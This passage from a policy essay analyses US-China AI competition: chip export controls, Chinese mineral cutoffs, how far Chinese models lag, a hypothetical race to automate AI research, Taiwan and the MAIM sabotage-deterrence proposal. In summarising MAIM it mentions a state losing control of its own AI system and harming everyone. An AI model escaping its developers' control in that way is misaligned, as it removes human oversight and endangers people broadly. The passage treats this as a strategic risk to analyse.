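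Finally, Fishman wants Congress to limit the president's use of sanctions. American officials have warned against overusing them since 2016 but have not used them any less, so he proposes laws that would restrict sanctions on treaty allies and put more sectors off limits unless Congress approves. This part of his advice comes closest to solving Fearon's commitment problem, because a law is harder to abandon than a president's promise. But the limits on sanctioning allies would not protect China, and he does not propose putting chips off limits, so Beijing would still have to rely on Washington's word.

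## What this means for a crisis in the AI race

A government that expects to trade with its rival for decades has a reason to hold back, because it would have to live with any retaliation. That reason weakens if the government thinks the next year or two will permanently settle who leads. Some American strategists expect AI to settle this. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes their belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

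The route they usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies already use AI to write code and run chips more efficiently. In the full version, models would build their successors without people. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) considers this not yet possible but perhaps near, and describes two camps. The AI developer Anthropic and many officials who favour tighter controls think the United States has a window of months to use its lead in compute. They add that American companies can slow down for safety only if China slows too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia treats self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress, and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips.

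Suppose the first camp is right that a country pulls ahead for good once it leads by six months. For a country with a three-month lead, one more month would make no difference, but three more would make the lead permanent. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists, so officials can't tell whether delaying a rival by three months would decide the race or waste their leverage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

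The strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. This increase does not mean China lost ground, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release.

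Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in early 2025, according to The Decoder.

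| What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks | 4–7 months | The Decoder |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 months | Digital Watch |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because it has narrowed over time, but more because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, shocked Washington in July. Until then, policymakers had taken comfort in a US lead of six to twelve months,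 according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse than the best models at hacking.

Others say the gap has almost closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent. Percentage differences in test scores are hard to interpret because the zero on these scales is arbitrary. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October, against 58 for the best American model. The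 difference was 5 percent on that index and 8 percent on Raschka's by December.

China lags roughly three to seven months behind the models that American companies sell. Its lag behind the best models those companies have built may be longer because, as Raschka points out, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### What the gap says about chip controls

Chinese AI models are less far behind than the gap in compute alone would predict. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but judge the two sides to be at parity in AI models. The Cipher Brief concludes that export controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies towards methods that need less hardware.

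By a rough calculation, each month that China trails the United States in compute has set its models back by only about a seventh to a third of a month. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 American compute will be about six times what Chinese firms can use, counting rented and smuggled chips. If American compute triples every year, a sixfold gap puts China about 20 months behind in compute, while its models are only three to seven months behind.

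People who think compute still sets the limit have good evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2 percent in the second. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, well below that pace. Feith adds that Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950PR still lags Nvidia's 2022 H100. Compute would matter even more if AI did the research, because a company with six times the compute could then run roughly six times as many AI researchers.

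The small lag may also reflect how much American technology reaches China anyway. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese users through university purchases, shipments via South-East Asia and a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it takes from the United States. They think distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be the most important part of the second group.

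Distillation makes the three-month figure a poor guide to a crisis. A company that can query a rival's model every day needs far less compute to follow than to lead. If an American company kept its best model to itself, its Chinese competitors would lose that help just when they most wanted to catch up. This dependence could also calm the race, because a follower that learns from the leader would slow down if the leader did.

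### A crisis with one year to run

Suppose that in early 2027 Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is a year from building a system that can do AI research without people. China's leaders believe such a system would give the United States a lasting advantage. They order more chips, rent more foreign compute and gather their best engineers in one project.

BIS notices the orders. Officials in Washington conclude that China is making its own dash, so they withdraw the H200 licences and strictly enforce the rule on rented chips. Rhodium Group estimates that measures like these, combined with a crackdown on smuggling, would widen the 2027 compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold. On the same assumptions as before, China's lag in compute would grow from 20 months to 27. If its lag in models grew in proportion, a cutoff would add one to three months.

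Most of the quick damage to China would come from losing access to rented chips. ServerNews reports an estimate that foreign clouds gave Chinese users the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Beijing could reduce the damage by moving chips from ordinary services to its highest-priority project. The American project that caused the alarm would continue unaffected.

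Beijing then stops issuing export licences for rare earths and lets its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony return. Car plants would be in trouble within weeks, as they were in 2025, and makers of missiles and jet engines soon after. The cutoff would hurt the AI project directly only if it stopped new chips from reaching it. If the project's compute was due to double smoothly over the year, and the project needs the whole year's computing to finish, the damage depends on when deliveries stop.

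| New chips stop arriving after | Computing lost within the year | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 31% | 5.3 months |
| 3 months | 19% | 2.8 months |
| 6 months | 10% | 1.2 months |
| 9 months | 3% | 8 days |

A minerals cutoff would affect deliveries only late in the period this table covers. TSMC usually has about 30 days' supply of rare earth materials, a wafer takes roughly three months to make, and packaging and installation take several more weeks. Deliveries would therefore continue for five or six months, and the project would lose about five weeks. This estimate assumes TSMC could find no other supply, but chip plants need small quantities and would pay almost any price, so they would be among the last buyers to go without.

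A long shortage of yttrium or indium phosphide would also slow the building of data centres, though the turbines and lasers already installed would keep working. Yttrium, for which China has required export licences since April 2025, goes into the heat-resistant coatings of gas turbines, and American data centres increasingly rely on these turbines for power. Makers of chip tools also use yttrium to protect the chambers where wafers are etched. The lasers that link AI servers need indium phosphide, and AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, has needed Chinese permits to export them since February 2025.

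Within a year, Chinese mineral controls mainly threaten arms production and ordinary industry, but they could also affect AI through the stock market. Kelly and Hirson note that AI investment is central to American growth and share prices, and American shares fell sharply when Trump threatened new tariffs over China's October 2025 controls. A deeper fall would make it harder to borrow for data centres.

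When shortages closed car plants in 2025, Washington eased its own restrictions. In this crisis Beijing would want something much bigger, such as a halt to the American project or inspectors inside it. A president who believed a lead in AI would be decisive would probably accept closed car plants for some months. One who agreed with Huang might settle quickly, since he would not think he was giving up much. Without a settlement, China would have used its strongest economic leverage and delayed its rival by perhaps five weeks.

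### What each side could misread

If an American company held back a model because it was dangerous, Chinese officials would see only that public releases had stopped. They could not tell whether the company was being cautious or secretly speeding up development. Americans can learn more about Moonshot's models because it publishes their weights, but they cannot see what China's government-backed laboratories keep private.

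Beijing could also mistake American domestic politics for strategy. BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, a form that lets an agency skip prior notice and comment and is often used in emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. On 23 November, after months of delay, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List. People in Washington connected these steps with a scandal at Nvidia and a lost election. An analyst in Beijing who already feared an American dash for AGI could easily see them as preparation for it.

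Kelly and Hirson warn that a Chinese breakthrough larger than DeepSeek's in early 2025 could push the US administration to tighten controls on chip-making tools. A breakthrough that relied largely on distillation would be weak evidence that China could take the lead, but officials under pressure to respond would have trouble telling in time whether a breakthrough was of this kind.

### The pressure to act first

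Cutoffs looked fairly safe in the earlier comparison with Schelling's burglar, because going first does little to disarm the other side. In that comparison, nothing bad happens if both sides wait, but someone who fears losing the AI race thinks that waiting is also harmful.

Let *C* be the cost to China of a mutual cutoff, *W* the cost of being left behind for good, and *e* the chance that a cutoff stops the American project in time. Acting pays if

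*e* × *W* > *C*

Suppose *C* is 10 and *e* is 5 percent. Then *W*, the loss from being left behind, must exceed 200 before a cutoff makes sense, and no ordinary trade loss is close to that large. But a leader who expects permanent subordination might put *W* in the thousands, and would then use even a cutoff that almost never works. Talk of a hundred-year dynasty is dangerous because it raises *W* for everyone who believes it, including people on the other side.

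A cutoff that works slowly also has to be used early. In the table above, stopping chip deliveries delays the project by five months if it happens on the first day, but by only about a week in the ninth month. A government that waits for good evidence of what its rival is building will act too late for its cutoff to matter, so it has to decide when the evidence is weakest. The same applies to an American cutoff aimed at a Chinese project.

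Washington also has reasons for restraint. It already leads in AI, and extending that lead by one to three months may not seem worth closed car plants. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely muddle along between trading and tightening, partly because officials worry about Chinese retaliation. Deterrence is therefore affecting AI policy itself, though it may fail if officials receive a report that China is a year from winning the AI race.

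### Taiwan

Taiwan's factories are the one place where Beijing could immediately stop the supply of new AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the AI chips that American companies design.

The journalist Craig Addison argued in a 2001 book that chips act as a "silicon shield" for Taiwan. A war would wreck plants that both economies need, so Beijing has a reason to leave them alone and Washington has a reason to defend them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 16.7 percent in the first year and America's by 6.7 percent. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cut China's output by 8.9 percent and America's by 3.3 percent.

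Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that if China cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose from their disappearance and more to gain, because the United States would lose them. Washington has restricted those sales, cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in general. Thompson would rather let China buy the chips and deny it the machines for making them.

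In normal times, the first argument is stronger. Chinese customers still accounted for about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024, mostly for chips that the controls do not cover, such as those in phones. Bloomberg's estimate also includes lost trade, sanctions and financial panic, which would hit China whether or not it could buy AI chips, so the controls have removed only a small part of the estimated cost.

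Thompson's argument is much stronger in the crisis described above. A blockade that stopped chip shipments on the first day would delay the American project by up to five months, longer than the gap between the best American and Chinese models in December 2026. China would lose few AI chips, because it gets few from Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Arizona and the chips American companies have bought but not yet installed would shorten the delay, but it would still be several times as long as any delay a minerals cutoff could cause. A Chinese leader who thought the race would settle everything might accept a loss of 8.9 percent of output to slow the American project that much.

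Beijing also has options short of a blockade. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) describes how Beijing could present a quarantine as customs control, leaving Washington and Taipei to decide whether to use force. In late December 2025 China held its largest drills around Taiwan until then, which many observers took as a rehearsal for a blockade. Customs inspections that held up chip cargoes for weeks would work much like slow export licensing, except that Beijing would be delaying Taiwan's exports instead of its own.

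Messingschlager worries most about bargaining. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion in credit guarantees, mainly to build up American chip-making. He thinks the deal may strengthen deterrence by raising America's stake in the island, but Beijing may also conclude from it that everything is negotiable and that some pressure would lead Washington to press Taipei for concessions. He cites CSIS war games in which a blockade tested how long a coalition would hold out. He also notes that Beijing may prefer to act sooner if it thinks Taiwan's defences are improving quickly. Rare earths raise the same problem of shrinking leverage.

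New chip factories in Arizona will eventually reduce the damage a blockade of Taiwan could do to American AI, but until they are ready, they give Beijing a reason to think that its opportunity to use a blockade is closing.

### Threatening the project itself

If cutting off supplies is too slow to stop an AI project, a government might threaten the project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes basing deterrence on that threat. They argue that no great power would let a rival pursue AI dominance unopposed, because the rival would either control everyone else or lose control of its own system and harm everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs, then with attacks on power supplies or cooling,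 and as a last resort with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to hold, states should make clear which AI projects would provoke sabotage, and it singles out fully automated AI research as the most dangerous kind. It also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill many civilians. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* similarly expects data centres to attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

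Critics doubt that states could reliably detect a rival's AI breakthroughs or deter them with sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that governments watching data centres and chip purchases could miss a breakthrough in methods that needed neither. More spying would help, but it could itself start a crisis. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubted that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone, since a company can copy its model to other sites and start again. He also pointed out that nuclear deterrence relies on everybody noticing an attack, while progress in AI is gradual and offers no obvious moment to strike.

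The small gap between American and Chinese models helps the proposal in one respect. If China is three months behind, sabotage only has to delay the American project by three months for China to catch up. But an even race is no safer than an uneven one if both sides still expect the winner to take everything.

A supply cutoff is milder than sabotage in most ways. It kills nobody, the government imposing it usually admits to some form of it, and it can be lifted as part of a bargain, whereas an attack on a power station could bring a military response. But a cutoff hurts carmakers while the rival's AI project goes on. A threat of sabotage can deter a bid for AI dominance because sabotage would make the bid fail. Withholding magnets would only make it more expensive, and anyone who expects to dominate for a century will pay the extra cost.

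Minerals might still be useful as an early warning. If Beijing withheld dysprosium and said it was objecting to an American AI project, it would show how seriously it took the project while both governments could still back down. The American refinery programme therefore has a drawback. As the United States depends less on Chinese minerals, Beijing loses its mildest way to object to an AI project, and its remaining options are more violent. Japan had no economic response to the oil embargo in 1941, and its leaders went from negotiation to war with little in between.

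### Steps that might steady the standoff

In the newest official step, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could clear up some of the misreadings described above, for instance by letting an American official explain that a company was withholding a model because it was unsafe. Beijing would have to answer and believe the explanation, and it has not always answered. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round under Joe Biden.

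Kelly and Hirson consider regular cabinet-level contact a precondition for the truce. They identify two working channels, one between Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the other between Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent and He already handle minerals and tariffs. It would make sense for them to hear about AI incidents too, because a crisis would involve both minerals and tariffs.

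Trump and Xi discussed joint guardrails for AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they agreed that some were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks contained this. Even if it were put in writing, that agreement would cover military decisions and not the race to automate AI research, which is the subject of the crisis above.

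Advance notice of new controls has a modest precedent. In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, set up a regular exchange with MOFCOM to explain how Washington enforces its export controls, and made clear that the controls themselves were not negotiable. Events in October 2025 support going further. MOFCOM announced its rule on foreign-made goods several weeks before it was due to take effect, and the two presidents reached their truce during those weeks. The American rule on rented chips took effect in three days. BIS had a reason to hurry, since buyers who hear about a ban in advance will stock up. Governments could announce a rule and freeze large orders until it started, but companies would object to that almost as much as to the ban.

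In November 2025 the White House claimed to have secured a protected civilian supply, saying that under the Busan agreement China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. A year later Bessent was still pressing for deliveries. One obstacle is that the same magnet can go into a car or a missile, so Beijing wants to know the final user, and American companies do not like disclosing it. The larger obstacle is that Washington listened in 2025 because car plants had closed. By guaranteeing civilian supply, Beijing would give up most of its leverage over AI policy, and it would expect something comparable in return, perhaps a guaranteed supply of older chips and of spare parts for chip-making machines.

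The most ambitious idea is to trade chips for verified limits on AI development. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed a version in 2024 called "Chips for Peace", after the American programme of the 1950s that shared nuclear technology with countries that accepted safeguards. Countries that regulated dangerous AI would get access to AI and its benefits, and the United States and its allies would deny chips to those that refused. To verify the limits, chips could save occasional snapshots of the model being trained, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023, and inspectors could compare these with the developer's declarations.

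China has shown that it distrusts monitored chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks on exported chips, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20. Beijing would also ask why only Chinese developers should accept limits. American officials who believe a lead in AI could be decisive would refuse inspections, and those who do not would see little reason to offer the trade.

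If the United States sold China chips in return for inspections, China could later expel the inspectors and keep using the chips. Renting avoids this problem because the provider can end access and see how much computing the customer uses. Rhodium Group considers a similar arrangement in a scenario where Chinese companies rent American chips only through the large American cloud providers. The American advantage in compute would fall from seven times in 2027 to five times by 2030, or to three times if China's own chip production also grew well. The arrangement would not cover Chinese developers training on Huawei chips at home, and Chinese firms already supplied about half the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. As that share grows, Washington will have less to offer in a deal.
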